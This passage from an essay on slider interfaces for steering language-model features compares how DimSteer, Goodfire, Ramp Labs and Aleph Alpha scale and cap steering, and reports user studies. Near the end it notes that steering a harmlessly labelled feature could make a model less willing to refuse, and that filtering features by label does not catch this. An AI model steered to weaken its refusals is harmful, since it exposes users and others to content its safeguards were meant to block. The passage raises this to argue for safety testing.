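Dials could be improved simply by describing a feature's trigger and its effect on separate lines. For the "primary" feature, these might read "Active on: the word 'primary'" and "When turned up: writes about school". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that no single combination of evidence was best for describing both, so separate lines would avoid a compromise. The second line should also state the strength and sign that produced the observed effect.

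The same slider setting should have a roughly equal effect for different features. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a tool that steers with vectors made from contrasting sentences. These vectors differ in length, and at a multiplier of 0.75, "marine biology" was too strong while "absurdism" was barely noticeable. Ramp Labs responded by adding low, medium and strong presets for each model. But a preset still multiplies both vectors by the same number, so it doesn't remove the difference.

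Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, scale each push to the length of the residual stream vector h at the current token:

h′ = h + |h| × Σ α_k v_k

Each v_k is a direction of length 1, and α_k is its slider setting, from −1.5 to 1.5. A setting of 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as h, so the size of the change is comparable across features, though vectors of the same length can still do different amounts of damage.

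Goodfire instead limited each slider to the feature's highest observed activity, in either direction. This keeps the feature closer to its normal range but can make a useful slider look weak. For example, the Eiffel Tower feature worked best at about twice its observed maximum.

Limiting each slider may not be enough when several are in use. In DimSteer, one slider at 1.5 adds a push 1.5 times as long as the original vector, h. If the push is perpendicular to h, the resulting vector has a cosine of about 0.55 with h. Three such pushes, also perpendicular to each other, add up to a push 2.6 times as long as h and reduce the cosine to 0.36. An interface should therefore limit the combined push as well.

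Some systems restrict steering more tightly. In Aleph Alpha's *User defined steering*, the operator sets the strength in a configuration file, usually after testing its effect on a set of outputs. *Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) offers a demonstration that caps activity along one direction to keep a model in its assistant role. A cap does nothing until the activity crosses the limit, so it should cause fewer side effects in ordinary conversations, but it can't introduce a new concept.

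Goodfire also let programmers steer one feature only when another was active, for example to add pirate speech when the conversation turned to whales. Here the "whales" feature acts only as a detector, the role that activation labels describe.

Sample outputs are probably the most useful addition for an individual user, who can use them to check the label and the strength together. They should cover several strengths and several unrelated prompts. Mallavarapu and Gu show example text for both ends of each slider and highlight what changed in the draft. In their study, 13 of 16 participants used the highlighting, and nine kept it on throughout. Participants generally agreed that the labels described the changes, but they were less sure that the sliders changed nothing else, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7.

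Such samples won't reveal effects on subjects they don't cover. A steered model that other people will rely on therefore also needs published tests of its abilities, its answers on related topics and its resistance to jailbreaks. Testing every Neuronpedia feature this way would be impractical, but a company could test the presets it offers and the combinations its customers deploy. Anthropic likewise concluded that feature-steered models would need careful evaluations before anyone deployed them.

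Screening features by label doesn't replace testing what they do when steered. According to Goodfire's *Our approach to safety*, the company removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content before releasing Ember. If it identified those features by what activated them, it could have missed a feature with a harmless label that made the model less likely to refuse when steered.

### Where dials are still useful

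Sliders can be useful when a person is exploring and reads every result. Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to revise texts both by prompting and with sliders. The median rating for mental demand was 5 out of 7 with prompting and 2 with sliders, while the median for perceived success was 6 with both. All 16 participants found the suggested dimensions relevant, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider called "Dissonance" that fitted the idea.

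DimSteer builds its sliders from responses to the current prompt rather than from SAE features. It generates 30 responses, finds the main directions in which the model's internal activity varies across them, and labels each direction from the texts at both ends. The sliders therefore only have to work for that prompt and don't have to behave the same way in every conversation. The study was small, and nobody independently judged the quality of the finished texts, so it mainly shows that people found the sliders easier to use.

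Prompts can have side effects too. Anthropic's prompts about abortion also changed answers about immigration. But other people can read and revise the request in a prompt, while they can learn very little from a slider set to 0.6 about what will change.

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* describes user tests of an interface built on Ember. In these tests, the most valuable use for laypeople was creating personas for particular purposes. Unexpected changes may do little harm if the persona is a character in a story, but they matter more if it is a tutor, because steering Llama 8B to be educational reduced its exam accuracy to about the level of guessing.
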